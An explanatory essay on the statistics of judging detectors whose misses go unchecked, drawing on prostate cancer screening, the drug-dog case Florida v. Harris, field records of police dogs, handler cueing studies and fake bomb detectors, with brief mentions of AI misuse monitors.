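# Judging the reliability of automated detectors when missed cases go unseen

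## What a detector's errors are and why its misses go uncounted

A detector is any person, animal, instrument or program that sorts cases into those it flags and those it passes. Drug-detection dogs sort cars, blood tests sort patients, airport scanners sort bags, and programs called misuse monitors sort people's conversations with AI models. When a detector flags a case, someone follows up, for example by searching the car or ordering a biopsy, and the result usually shows whether the flag was right. Hardly anyone checks the cases it passed, so its mistakes among them don't appear in the ordinary record of its work. A detector can therefore have years of respectable results while missing most of what its owners want it to catch. Courts, medical regulators and AI companies all have to decide how far to trust such detectors, and they all need the same small amount of arithmetic to do it.

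### Four outcomes and four rates

Every case has a true status. It is positive if the car holds drugs or the patient has the disease, and negative otherwise. Since the detector either flags the case or passes it, four outcomes are possible. A true flag is a positive that the detector flags, and a false alarm is a negative that it flags. A miss is a positive that it passes, and a true pass is a negative that it passes. (Statisticians usually write true positive, false positive, false negative and true negative.) Four rates follow from the counts:

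- recall = true flags ÷ (true flags + misses)
- false alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + true passes)
- precision = true flags ÷ (true flags + false alarms)
- prevalence = (true flags + misses) ÷ all cases

Recall is the share of positives that the detector catches, and the miss rate is one minus recall. In medicine, recall is called "sensitivity", precision is called "positive predictive value", and one minus the false alarm rate is called "specificity". In police records, precision is called the "hit rate".

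Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, calculate the rates for a study of 2,162 men with raised levels of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood protein that doctors use to screen for prostate cancer. The detector flagged men whose PSA density, the blood level divided by the volume of the prostate, was 0.08 or above. For simplicity, Monaghan and colleagues treat the biopsy results as the truth. Measured against them, the detector produced 489 true flags, 1,400 false alarms, 10 misses and 263 true passes. Recall was therefore 98% (489 of 499), the false alarm rate 84%, precision 26% and prevalence 23%. The ten misses are known only because every man in the study had a biopsy, including the 273 who would not have had one if the density test had decided.

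Recall and the false alarm rate stay roughly stable when the same detector moves to a different population, though Monaghan and colleagues note that in practice some features of the population can shift them. Precision does not stay stable, because it depends on how many positives there are to find:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

If a detector has a recall of 75% and a false alarm rate of 2.1%, about 60% of its flags are correct when 4% of cases are positive. The same detector's flags are correct only about 3.5% of the time when one case in a thousand is positive. *SITO* (2026), an evaluation of a commercial service that screens text for harmful content, uses test sets balanced between harmful and harmless messages. Because that mix is far from what a moderator sees, it recalculates precision for assumed prevalences of 1%,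 5% and 10%.

### How the misses disappear

A detector's misses go uncounted when only the cases it flags are checked. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, describe this problem in PSA screening. Doctors normally recommend a biopsy only to men above some threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so they have little information on whether the men below it have cancer. Justice Kagan made a similar observation in *Florida v. Harris* (2013), a US Supreme Court case about a drug-detection dog: an officer will not search a car if the dog does not alert to it. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) reports on a program that looks for intruders probing a company's user directory. Security analysts review only what the program flags, so nobody can compute its recall on live data. Precision, which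 was 81% in live use, became the main measure of its performance in production because it could be computed.

Machine-learning researchers call this situation "selective labels". In the standard illustration, from *The Selective Labels Problem*, a court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge grants bail. An earlier decision determines which cases have known outcomes, and those cases are not a random sample of the whole.

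Suppose a detector screens 10,000 cases and flags 500. Investigators check all 500 and find that 300 are positive, but nobody checks the other 9,500. Those unchecked cases could include 100 positives or 2,700.

| | 100 positives passed | 2,700 positives passed |
|---|---|---|
| True flags | 300 | 300 |
| False alarms | 200 | 200 |
| Misses | 100 | 2,700 |
| True passes | 9,400 | 6,800 |
| Precision | 60% | 60% |
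| Prevalence | 4% | 30% |
| False alarm rate | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| Recall | 75% | 10% |

The first detector catches three in four positives and the second catches one in ten, but both have the same field record of 10,000 cases and 500 flags, 300 of them confirmed. Reading the log more carefully would not reveal the difference, because the log does not record the positives a detector misses.

The record does fix the product of recall and prevalence, which is the 3% of all cases that are confirmed flags. That fits a recall of 75% with a prevalence of 4%, a recall of 10% with a prevalence of 30%, or any other pair with the same product. Recall could be anywhere from about 3%, if all 9,500 passed cases were positive, to 100%, if none were. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014), a review of the statistics of the problem, describes the general version, a "test ignorance region" that contains every combination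 of sensitivity and specificity consistent with the data. Narrowing this region requires either outside knowledge of the prevalence or checking some of the passed cases.

Checking only some cases can mislead more than checking none if whoever calculates recall ignores how those cases were chosen. Alonzo gives an example with 1,000 subjects, 100 of them ill, and a test whose true recall is 80%. The test flags 80 of the ill subjects and 90 of the healthy ones. Doctors verify everyone the test flagged and one in ten of those it passed, so they find only 2 of the 20 misses. Recall calculated from the verified subjects is then 80 out of 82, or 98%. This distortion, called verification bias, arises when flagged cases are checked more often than passed ones, and it can be corrected if the rate of checking is known. Precision is 47% with either full or partial checking, because it depends only on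 flagged subjects and the doctors verified all of those. A report can therefore give an accurate precision alongside a badly wrong recall.

Some reports also use "miss rate" for a different quantity, the share of passed cases that are positive. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a security census of the servers that connect AI models to outside tools, reports a miss rate of 1.7% in this sense. Its raters read 120 files that a code scanner had passed and found a real problem in 2. The paper also states that the scanner's recall across the whole population cannot be identified. Where positives are rare, a low rate of this kind is weak evidence that the detector catches most of them. In the left-hand column of the table above, only about 1% of passed cases are positive, yet the detector misses a quarter of all positives.

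### Three kinds of evidence

A certification test runs a detector on cases whose true status the testers already know, because they hid the drugs or wrote the harmful messages themselves. They can therefore count the misses and measure both recall and the false alarm rate. The test's weakness is that its cases differ from real ones. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns of "spectrum bias", which arises when a study enrols only very healthy and severely ill people. Such a study leaves out the intermediate patients, who are hardest to diagnose, and makes the device look better than it will in use. Precision measured on a test set is also of little use to a buyer. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that for AI misuse monitors, whoever builds the benchmark sets the prevalence,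 and sets it far above the level in deployment.

A field record is a log of a detector's flags in real use and what followed from them. It covers real cases under real working conditions, and it gives the number of flags and, if someone follows them up, their precision. That precision depends on what counts as positive. *ADR* (2026) describes a security system that watches AI agents inside a company. Analysts labelled 34% of its alerts as true, 49% as false, and 17% as true but non-malicious, mostly caused by the company's own security testers. Precision is 51% if that last group counts as positive and 34% if it doesn't. The alerts contain no information about the sessions that the system didn't flag.

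Independent confirmation is evidence of a case's true status that does not depend on whether the detector flagged it. By the FDA's definition, a reference standard must separate patients who have the condition from those who do not, without considering the result of the test under study. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of an AI system for mental health conversations, had clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random, regardless of how the automated classifiers had labeled them. This is the only one of the three that can find misses among real cases, but it takes a lot of clinicians' time for what it reveals. If 600 random conversations contain no missed case, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, which is a great many conversations in a large service. The clinicians can also overlook cases. Without independent confirmation, errors tend to make the detector look more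 accurate than it is. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed field studies of lie detectors and found that many had no clear, independent way to determine the truth, and that some included cases whose outcome the polygraph examination had itself affected. It concluded that such studies very probably overestimate accuracy.

### Which error matters depends on the use

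When a flag leads to a search or an accusation, an error harms someone the detector flagged. That person's concern is precision, the share of flags that are correct. In the 10,000-case example, precision is 60% whether the detector missed 100 guilty parties or 2,700. The field record therefore has most of the information needed to judge a detector for this use, if investigators have correctly determined whether each flag was right.

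Decisions about passed cases, such as letting a passenger board, sending a patient home or allowing a conversation with an AI model to continue, cause harm when the detector has missed something. A man cleared by the PSA density test wants to know how many cleared men have cancer (10 of 273, or about 4%). The hospital running the programme also wants to know how many cancers the test misses (10 of 499). A record of flagged cases is not enough to calculate either figure.

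Most detectors have a threshold, and moving it reduces one type of error while increasing the other. In the prostate study, lowering the cut-off from 0.08 to 0.05 raised recall from 98% to 99.6% and the false alarm rate from 84% to 97%, while raising it to 0.15 cut the false alarm rate to 43% and recall to 72%. The tradeoff is much worse when positives are rare. The National Research Council imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, taking a polygraph test more accurate than the research gave reason to expect. If the test is set to catch most spies, 1,606 people fail, including 8 of the spies. Only 41 people fail if it is set to limit false alarms, but just 2 of them are spies. The second setting has about ten times the precision and classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, yet it misses eight of the ten spies. The Council advised using a failed test, if at all, only as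 a trigger for further investigation, and paying close attention to the implications of false negatives, particularly when a test flags few people.

When a person checks every flag, false alarms take up some time but do little other harm. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) therefore argues that recall is the measure that matters for its scanners, unless false alarms become very common. For the same reason, *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tuned a single detector of malicious software packages in two ways. For the maintainers of PyPI, the public store of Python packages, the researchers held false alarms to 0.1%. For a company that would rather waste an engineer's time than install a malicious package, they accepted a setting with 10% false alarms and 90% recall on earlier test data. Over 37 days the company's engineers handled 46 false alerts, which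 took a few minutes a day. No attack occurred in that time, so the trial could not measure how well the detector catches malicious packages, which is what the company cared about. The reported 97% accuracy covers only harmless packages, so a detector that never flagged anything would have scored 100%.

Missed cases can also mislead people who use a detector to count things rather than to search for cases or clear them. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) examines a language model that labels job postings as remote or not, so that economists can compare pay. The model was almost always right when it labelled a posting "remote", so a researcher who read a sample of flagged postings would have seen no reason to check further. Removing the few false alarms moved the estimated pay difference by less than a hundredth of a log point (roughly 1%). The remote postings that the model missed distorted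 the estimate because they were counted as office jobs in the comparison group.

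## Drug-detection dogs and the dispute over test records and field records

In *Florida v. Harris*, the US Supreme Court considered what a state must prove about a drug-detection dog before police may rely on its alerts. Florida's highest court had required records of the dog's performance in the field as well as in training. The justices unanimously rejected that requirement and said that tests were better evidence, partly because nobody learns about the drugs a dog misses in the field. They were mostly right about what each kind of record leaves out, but the legal question was how likely a search is to find something, and that can't be determined from test results alone.

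### Two stops of the same truck

On 24 June 2006 William Wheetley, a sheriff's officer in Liberty County, Florida, pulled over Clayton Harris's truck for an expired licence plate. According to the opinion, published on FindLaw, Harris was shaking and breathing rapidly and had an open can of beer in the cup holder. He refused to let Wheetley search the truck, so Wheetley walked his dog Aldo around it. Aldo, who was trained to detect methamphetamine and four other drugs, alerted at the driver's door handle. Wheetley found none of the five drugs inside, but he did find 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. Harris admitted that he regularly cooked the drug at home. While Harris was out on bail, Wheetley stopped him again, this time for a broken brake light. Aldo alerted at the same door handle, but Wheetley searched the truck and found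 nothing of interest.

Harris asked the trial court to exclude the evidence from the first stop, arguing that Aldo's alert had not given Wheetley sufficient grounds to search. The state relied on Aldo's training. In 2004 Aldo had completed a 120-hour police course with a different handler, and a private company called Drug Beat had certified him for one year. He and Wheetley took a 40-hour refresher course together in 2005, and they trained for four hours every week. Wheetley hid drugs in some vehicles or buildings and left others empty. The training logs showed that Aldo always found the hidden drugs and that he performed "satisfactorily", the higher of two possible grades, on every training day. The opinion gives no count of his alerts in places where there was nothing to find.

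Harris's lawyer did not contest the training. She asked about the certificate, which had expired the year before the first stop (Florida law did not require one), and about Aldo's performance in the field. Wheetley conceded that he kept records only of alerts that led to arrests, so the first stop would go into his records and the second would not. Precision calculated from such a log would be close to 100% for any dog, because the log leaves out searches that found nothing.

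### Florida's list and the Supreme Court's answer

The trial court admitted the evidence, but the Florida Supreme Court reversed. It held that training and certification were not enough to show that a dog was reliable. The state had to produce:

- the dog's training and certification records, with an explanation of what they meant
- its field performance records, including alerts that no find had verified
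- evidence of the handler's experience and training
- any other objective evidence the officer had about the dog's reliability

The Florida judges put most weight on the field records. They wanted to know how often the dog had alerted when officers found no drugs, because a high number might mean that the handler was prompting the dog or that the dog could not tell a lingering smell from actual drugs. In their view, an officer who did not keep full records could never have good reason to trust his dog. One judge dissented and would have accepted Aldo's training history, since Harris had offered nothing to challenge it.

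When the case reached the US Supreme Court, Justice Kagan first objected to the use of a fixed list. Police may search a car without a warrant if they have "probable cause", which the Court defines as a fair probability of finding contraband or evidence of a crime. Judges are supposed to assess that probability from all the circumstances, so strong evidence on one point can make up for a gap on another. Under Florida's rule, a missing field record ruled out probable cause however good the rest of the evidence was, so a dog new to the job could never qualify.

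Kagan then argued that field records are weak evidence. They leave out a dog's misses and can greatly exaggerate its false alarms. If the dog alerts and the officer finds nothing, the dog may still have been right. The officer may have missed drugs that were well hidden or present in small quantities, or the dog may have smelled drugs that had been in the car or on the driver earlier. A controlled test has neither problem, because its designers know where the drugs are.

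The treatment of residual odours mattered to the result. Florida's judges had counted an alert to a residual odour as an error, but Kagan thought this misunderstood the dogs' job, which is to recognise an odour and alert to it even when the drug has gone. A police manual she cited gives the example of four skiers who smoke cannabis in a car park before going up the mountain. A dog that alerts to their car five minutes later has performed correctly, even though there are no drugs inside. She thought Aldo had probably smelled methamphetamine that Harris had left on the door handle.

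The Court therefore concluded that a judge may presume a dog's alert provides probable cause if a genuine organisation has certified the dog after testing it in a controlled setting. The same applies to an uncertified dog that has recently completed a training programme that tested its ability to find drugs. Kagan added that police forces have their own reasons to want accurate dogs, because inaccurate ones waste officers' time and expose them to unnecessary risk.

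A defendant may rebut the presumption. He can argue that the programme's standards were too lax or its methods faulty, examine how the dog or its handler scored, and call his own experts. He can also question the handler about the dog's field history, which the Court conceded "may sometimes be relevant". Even if the dog is generally reliable, he can challenge the particular alert, for example by showing that the officer cued the dog or that the team was working in unfamiliar conditions. Harris had not challenged Aldo's training at trial. His lawyers first raised the lack of blind testing, in which the handler does not know where the drugs are, before the Supreme Court, which would not consider it. NC Criminal Law's *Alert by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* (2013), a summary published the day after the ruling, took it to mean that such an alert is normally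 enough even without records showing that the dog has performed well in the field.

### What an alert has to prove

Whether there is a fair probability of finding drugs depends on the dog's precision in circumstances like these, which missed cars don't affect. Kagan came close to acknowledging this when she described the exaggeration of false alarms as "more relevant here" than the missing false negatives. Her point about misses is true, and it matters a great deal to a border agency that wants to know how much cocaine is getting through, but it has no bearing on whether Wheetley was entitled to open Harris's truck.

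Kagan's point about false alarms is partly right. When drugs are in the car and the officer fails to find them, the record understates the dog's precision. When the dog smells drugs that are no longer there, it has done its job, but the driver has still been searched and the car contains no drugs. If half of a dog's alerts are responses to old smells alone, at most half can lead to drugs, however good the dog's nose is. The share could be a little higher if one counts other evidence of drug crime, such as Harris's pills. Kagan answered that a well-trained dog's alert still establishes a fair probability of finding drugs or evidence. That may well be true, but it is a claim about frequency, and her opinion gives no figure for it.

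Residual odour can also explain every fruitless search, so if a handler always accepts that explanation, no roadside result can count against the dog. *Canine Sniffs* (Lammers) quotes a handler who testified that his dog "doesn't give any false positives" and that officers were merely unable to verify some of its alerts. *Probable Cause on a Leash* (Phipps, 2014) describes a Wisconsin deputy who used the same reasoning to credit his dog with 100% accuracy.

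A certification test does avoid that difficulty, but to get from its results to precision one also needs the prevalence, here the share of sniffed cars that have drugs in them. Suppose a careful test shows that a dog has 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate. For every 1,000 cars it sniffs, the results would be:

| Share of cars with drugs | Cars with drugs | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision |
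|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 30% | 300 | 270 | 70 | 79% |

The dog is equally good in all three rows. Its alert multiplies the odds of drugs by nine (90% divided by 10%), whatever the odds were beforehand. At 2% prevalence, the odds rise from 2:98 to 18:98, so drugs are still unlikely.

The Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to put a number on probable cause, so how high precision has to be is unsettled. Phipps cites a 1982 survey in which 166 federal judges gave numbers. The average was about 45%, and 148 judges chose a figure between 30% and 60%, though two said 10% and one said 90%. By that average, an alert from the dog in the table would be enough for probable cause if at least roughly 8% of the cars it sniffs contain drugs. Before *Harris*, federal appeals courts had accepted dogs that were right 62%, 60%, 54% and 50% of the time.

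Phipps describes a real example of the low-prevalence row, the roadblock in *Merrett v. Moore* (1995), where dogs sniffed about 1,450 cars. They alerted to 28, but only one of the resulting searches led to an arrest for possessing drugs that the dogs were trained to detect. If nearly all the cars were free of drugs, the dogs' false alarm rate was still only about 2%, which would look excellent in a certification test.

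The Court's position has much in its favor, however. The precision in a field record depends on the officers as well as the dog. Phipps gives the example of a dog with 95% recall and a 6% false alarm rate. If officers use it on random cars, 2% of which contain drugs, its alerts are right 24% of the time. If they use it only on cars they have some reason to suspect, such as one with a marijuana-leaf sticker on the windscreen, and 10% of those contain drugs, the figure rises to 64%. A mediocre dog with a selective handler can therefore have a better record than an excellent dog that screens everyone, and a judge who treated the record as a grade for the dog would misjudge both. Some dogs also have no record yet, or too few alerts for a percentage to mean much.

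These seem to be good reasons not to require field records, but much weaker reasons to discount a record that exists. The driver is objecting to the whole process that led to the search, including the officer's choice of car, and a record of similar stops measures how that process performs. Kagan also warned against judging probable cause in hindsight by what a search turned up. That is fair about a single search, and Harris's lawyers probably did make too much of two fruitless sniffs. A rate from hundreds of earlier alerts is different, because the officer could know it before the next alert.

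### What dogs' field records show

The biggest record comes from the New South Wales Ombudsman, the independent official who oversees the Australian state's public agencies. The Ombudsman's *Review of the Police Powers (Drug Detection Dogs) Act 2001* (2006) covers 17 dogs used in 470 operations over two years, mainly to screen people on public transport, in bars and on the street. The dogs alerted 10,211 times. Police searched almost everyone the dogs picked out and found drugs after 2,664 of the alerts, or 26%. Nobody recorded how many people the dogs had sniffed. The review had only anecdotes about misses, such as a claim that heroin users escaped notice by carrying the drug in their mouths.

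The police told the Ombudsman that the dogs were about 70% accurate. They reached this figure by counting as correct the 4,456 searches that found no drugs but in which the person admitted some contact with them, which brought the total to 7,120 out of 10,211. The Ombudsman rejected the figure for several reasons. In a sample he audited, about a fifth of the admissions came from people who said only that others had been smoking near them, and the police said they knew of no scientific evidence that this would make a dog alert. Other people admitted to using drugs weeks or months earlier, sometimes more than a year. Smelling of cannabis is also not an offence. The 70% figure is the wrong one for deciding whether to search someone. It may be some guide to how well the dogs detect odours, though even that use relies on many convenient explanations.

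Some evidence supports Kagan's point about hidden drugs. One handler told the review that after colleagues had searched a man and cleared him, the handler pulled apart the man's bread roll and found about ten grams inside. But the dogs also alerted to people carrying methadone and prescription medicines, and neither a careless search nor an old smell explains those cases.

The share of alerts that led to a find ranged from 7% to 56% between dogs, although all of them were Labradors from one police unit that retested them every three months. The two extreme figures rest on few alerts (57 and 180). But Phipps gives rates of 27% and 12% for the two busiest dogs, which made 3,604 alerts between them, and that gap is too large to be chance. Some of the gap may reflect where each dog worked. Drugs turned up after 47% of alerts in the police district of Flemington, where many of the searches took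 place at a music festival, and after only 15% in Burwood. The way handlers rewarded the dogs may have mattered too. The police said that handlers fed a dog only once they knew it had found drugs, but the Ombudsman's observers saw handlers feeding their dogs after most alerts, whatever the search found. That could teach a dog to alert to people who aren't carrying anything.

The dog in the table above would produce a 26% rate of finds if just under 4% of the people it sniffed had drugs on them, so that rate does not prove that the dogs were bad. But three-quarters of the people searched had no drugs, and the Ombudsman concluded, with support from senior counsel, that a dog's alert should not by itself give police the reasonable suspicion they need for a search. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *NSW Police Use of Drug Dogs and Strip Searches Slammed as Ineffective* reports that police procedures in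 the state now say the same. The article also gives newer figures from a July 2025 report by two advocacy groups. Between 2014 and 2023, police carried out 6,716 strip searches after a dog's alert and found drugs in 2,713 of them, or 40%. This does not show an improvement on 26%, because it covers only people officers chose to strip-search.

*Tribune analysis* (Hinkel and Mahr, 2011) examined three years of state data on traffic stops by police departments in the Chicago suburbs. Officers found drugs or drug paraphernalia after 44% of alerts, close to the average figure in the survey of judges. The rate for Hispanic drivers was 27%. Reason's *Four-Legged Warrants*, which dates the stops to 2007–2009, adds that even the dogs' defenders conceded that traces of old drugs did not fully explain the false alarms.

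Phipps gives figures for individual departments. In McHenry County, the dogs alerted 103 times and officers found something 32% of the time, but only once in eight searches of Hispanic drivers. That is weak evidence on its own, because a 32% rate would produce a result at least that low about one time in five. In Naperville, the rate was 47% overall, but officers found something only once in twelve searches of Hispanic drivers, a result that chance would produce less than one time in a hundred. Such a gap has at least two possible explanations. Officers may have had the dogs sniff Hispanic drivers' cars with less cause for suspicion, or handlers who expected to find drugs may have prompted more alerts. The totals can't distinguish between the two. Either would make an alert weaker evidence for one group of drivers than for another, and a certificate would not show this.

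The Illinois State Police record is more informative than most because it includes the number of sniffs. Over eleven months the dogs sniffed 252 stopped vehicles and alerted to 136 of them, and 35 of those alerts led to a drug find and an arrest, a precision of 26%. If these results are taken as the truth, the dogs gave 101 false alarms and correctly passed at most 116 vehicles, so they alerted to at least 47% of the vehicles without drugs. A dog with 90% recall and a 10% false alarm rate could not have produced these numbers, because it would have alerted to 54% of vehicles only if about 55% of them contained drugs, and then more than 90% of its alerts would have been correct. Old smells, poor searches and finds that did not lead to an arrest could account for part of the difference, but it is hard to believe that they account for all of it.

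Courts have accepted dogs with high alert rates. In *United States v. Bentley* (2015), the federal appeals court in Chicago considered a dog named Lex, who alerted 93% of the times officers called on him. Officers found drugs after 59.5% of his alerts, and the court held that this was enough. But if Lex alerted to nearly every car, most of that 59.5% must have come from the officers' choice of cars to sniff, and his alerts added very little to what they already suspected.

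### How lower courts have applied the ruling

After *Harris*, the law professor Kit Kinports predicted that the presumption would turn into a fixed rule. She pointed out that the police hold the training records and that a driver who did not see the sniff can't know whether the handler cued the dog. The evidence for her prediction is mixed so far. Up to May 2020, the legal database Westlaw contained 141 federal district court opinions that resolved a contested question of probable cause under *Harris*. In 12 of them (8.5%), the court found the dog's alert insufficient.

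Nine of the twelve cases depended at least partly on the dog's training or training records. In *United States v. Diaz*, the government offered no evidence of how often the dog had failed in certification and training. The judge in *United States v. Esteban* criticised a certification programme that lacked randomised, double-blind tests, and also counted the dog's many recent false alarms in the field against it. In *United States v. Acosta*, a magistrate accepted that a genuine organisation had certified the dog but still recommended excluding the evidence. The training records omitted false alarms and skipped several months, and the government did not produce the field records it had. These judges looked beyond the certificate to the dog's performance figures, including the false alarm rate, which the *Harris* opinion never gave for Aldo.

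The other three cases concerned the sniff itself. In *United States v. Heald*, a dog used to cool nights had to work in the heat, paid little attention and did not alert as he had been trained to. In *United States v. Wilson*, the judge watched the video and found no credible evidence that the dog had alerted at all. Dashboard and body cameras have made such challenges easier than Kinports expected.

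Courts disagree most about field records, the evidence that bears most directly on precision. In *United States v. White*, a federal court in Maine refused to let a defendant see a dog's existing field records, citing the Supreme Court's low opinion of such data. The Maine court appears to have misread the Supreme Court. Wheetley had never kept a full record, and Kagan was deciding whether its absence should defeat the state's case. She did not say that the police could withhold a record they had. Other federal courts have often ordered the government to hand over field records.

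Judges also see a skewed sample of searches. A defendant asks a court to exclude evidence only when the police have found some, so almost every alert that judges review was followed by a successful search. Drivers whose cars held nothing illegal rarely have a case to bring. Harris's second stop came before a court only because the first had led to a prosecution.

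## Judging a test with known answers

*Harris* lets judges presume that a certified dog is reliable, but gives little detail about what a certification test should contain. Anyone handed a certificate can check, in order, who set the test, how they chose the positives and the blanks (cases with nothing to find), whether the handler and the assessor knew the answers, how many trials there were, and how closely the test cases resemble real ones. Most examples below involve detection dogs, but the same checks apply to any detector.

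### Who set the test and how they chose the cases

Regional associations certify many police dogs in the United States. KUNR's *Eliminating Police Bias When Handling Drug-Sniffing Dogs* (2017) reports that some of these groups have tougher methods than others, and you can't tell which from the pass mark. Karpinsky, Browning and colleagues (2025), in *Explosive detection canines in the field*, tested 56 working teams against Standard 092, a US standard for explosives dogs published in December 2022. A team passes if it finds 90% of the hidden explosives with a false alert rate below 10%. None of the 54 teams that completed at least a full day passed. The best found 88%, and 46 found less than 70%.

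NAPWDA, one of the associations that certify police dogs, has almost the same pass mark, 91.6%. Either its dogs are much better than the ones in the study or its test is easier. Karpinsky and colleagues think an easier test is more likely, noting that critics have faulted other certification tests for small search areas and vague requirements. They also acknowledge that heat, fatigue and unfamiliar explosives hurt their teams' performance. In any case, a score of 90% on one certification test can't be compared with 90% on another.

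It also matters whether the testers report failed attempts. If the pass mark is 18 out of 20, a dog that finds 80% of hidden drugs has about a 21% chance of passing. If it can take the test three times, its chance of passing at least once is about 50%.

The positives and the blanks should differ only in the thing that the detector is supposed to find. *Cueing and Probable Cause* (Ensminger and Papet, 2011) describes an Oregon case in which a defence expert suggested that dogs might pass the certification test by following the scent of whoever had hidden the drugs. The state answered that the people who placed the drugs wore gloves and walked through many other parts of the area, so their scent led nowhere in particular. The editorial *Working Dogs* reports that Guest and colleagues did find a problem of this kind with a group of medical detection dogs, whose performance dropped sharply. The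 researchers found that test strips had been put in some urine samples and not others, and that this difference had helped the dogs in early training.

Something similar may affect explosives dogs. In the Standard 092 trials, the teams falsely alerted most often to marker pens and anti-static bags, which trainers use to label and store explosives. A test that included those items only alongside explosives would have counted the same alerts as successes.

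A test without blanks can't measure false alarms, and a dog that alerted to everything would score 100%. If the test site is clean, an alert to a blank is also harder to blame on old smells. In *Arizona v. Wright* (2009), a judge excluded the evidence from a search partly because the dog's certification records suggested that it tended to alert to blank vehicles or that its handler was prompting it. The judge reasoned that residual odour might have explained the dog's false alerts on the road but was unlikely to explain one during certification.

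### Whether the handler and the assessor knew the answers

A handler who knows where the drugs are can unintentionally lead a dog to them. The classic case of unintended cueing is Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to small movements by the people around him. *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes* (Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer, 2011) tested whether a handler's belief could influence a dog team's alerts when there was nothing to find.

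The researchers recruited 18 certified teams that searched for drugs, explosives or both, and took them to a church that was unlikely to have held either. They told the handlers that each of four rooms might contain up to three target scents, and that red paper would mark the spot in two of the rooms, according to their university (UC Davis, 2011). In fact, they hid no drugs or explosives in any room. One room was left as it was, one had the red paper, one had hidden sausage and tennis balls to attract the dog, and one had red paper marking where the sausage and balls were hidden. Each team searched every room twice, for five minutes each time, while an observer who did not know how the rooms differed recorded each alert the handler reported.

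Every alert was therefore an error. The handlers reported 225 of them, and 123 of the 144 searches (85%) included at least one. One team seems to have made no errors in its eight searches, so the other 17 teams had only 13 error-free searches out of 136. In the rooms with red paper, the handlers reported more alerts at the paper than anywhere else. They also reported more alerts at the paper than at the sausage and tennis balls. Three handlers admitted deliberately prompting their dogs at the marked spots.

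This is good evidence that a handler's beliefs affect where alerts occur, but weaker evidence about how many false alerts those beliefs cause. The rooms without paper had more clean searches, but the average number of alerts did not differ between the four conditions. The handlers also had reason to expect a target in every room. Since there was no room they believed to be empty, we can't tell how much of the 85% came from belief and how much these teams would have produced anyway.

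Among other objections, Ensminger and Papet argue that some smell may have remained in the rooms, because an experimenter had carried bagged marijuana and gunpowder into all four at the start of each day to keep up the pretence. There was also no uncontaminated room for comparison. Lit and colleagues pointed out that no dog had alerted near the doors where the containers had stood. Leftover smell also would not explain why alerts clustered at the red paper.

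The lack of video is a more serious problem. Nobody could check afterwards whether a dog had alerted or its handler had only said so. The police will search a driver's car either way, but a trainer needs to know whether to correct the dog or the handler. Ensminger and Papet also argue that the setup is more like a case in which police have watched someone put drugs in a car than an ordinary stop on a hunch. That seems right, and it is a reason not to treat 85% as an estimate of false alarms on the road.

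Many trainers and handlers denounced the study, and KUNR reports that Lit couldn't get their cooperation for further research. Nine years later, DeChant, Ford and Hall tried a version without deception in *Effect of Handler Knowledge of the Detection Task on Canine Search Behavior* (2020). Twenty professional teams and 39 hobby ("sport") teams searched three areas, the last of which was blank. The researchers told about half the handlers that there were two targets and one blank area, and told the others nothing about the number of targets. Informed and uninformed teams gave false alerts in the blank area about equally often.

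The two groups also reported the same expectation of finding something in the last area, so the instructions had apparently not changed what the handlers believed. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of belief, although it is sometimes read as a failure to confirm the earlier result. It does show that false alerts in empty rooms are common even when nobody has misled the handlers. At least one false alert came from 8 of the 20 professional teams and 20 of the 39 sport teams.

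The assessor can give the answer away too. A test is single-blind if the assessor knows where the targets are and the handler does not, and double-blind if neither knows. In a second experiment, DeChant and colleagues found similar accuracy whether the assessor watched the search or faced a wall. This is only mildly reassuring about single-blind tests, because the assessor was a researcher who was well aware of unintentional cues, only 14 professional teams took part, and someone in the room knew the answer even in the supposedly double-blind searches.

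### Fraudulent bomb detectors

Blinding matters most when the detector does nothing. In the 1990s a South Carolina company sold the Quadro Tracker, a plastic handle with a swivelling antenna, to American schools and police forces as a detector of drugs, weapons and explosives. Investigators found no working parts inside, and a federal court banned its sale in 1996. A British businessman, James McCormick, later sold several governments the ADE 651, which also had no working means of detection. Iraq spent tens of millions of pounds on the devices and used them at checkpoints in place of physical searches. In 2013 a British court sentenced McCormick to ten years in prison for fraud.

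Such a device can do well in a demonstration if the operator knows or guesses where the explosive is, because a slight tilt of the hand swings the antenna toward it. The operator may be honest and not notice the tilt. Using the device at a checkpoint doesn't reveal the problem either, because soldiers search the cars the antenna points to and wave the others through.

A double-blind trial keeps the operator from knowing the right answer. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, ran one in 2002 on a similar device called the MOLE and found that it did no better than chance. In 2010 the Thai government tested another, the GT200, by hiding explosive in one of four boxes. Its operators chose the right box in 4 of 20 attempts, while guessing would get about 5 right. Neither trial required understanding how the device was supposed to work. Twenty attempts were enough to test the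 sellers' claim of near-perfect detection, but it takes many more to tell a good detector from a fairly good one.

### What the dog standards require

Dog certification has adopted some of these precautions, but unevenly. The narcotics guideline of SWGDOG, an expert group that wrote US guidance on detection dogs between 2004 and 2014, has three forms of assessment. In the simplest, an odour recognition test, the handler knows how many targets there are but not where they are. This makes false alarms less likely, because a handler who knows there are two targets can stop after two finds. In the comprehensive assessment, which must include a blank search, the handler knows neither the number of targets nor their locations, but the assessor knows both. Only the third form, the double-blind assessment, requires that nobody at the site know the answers.

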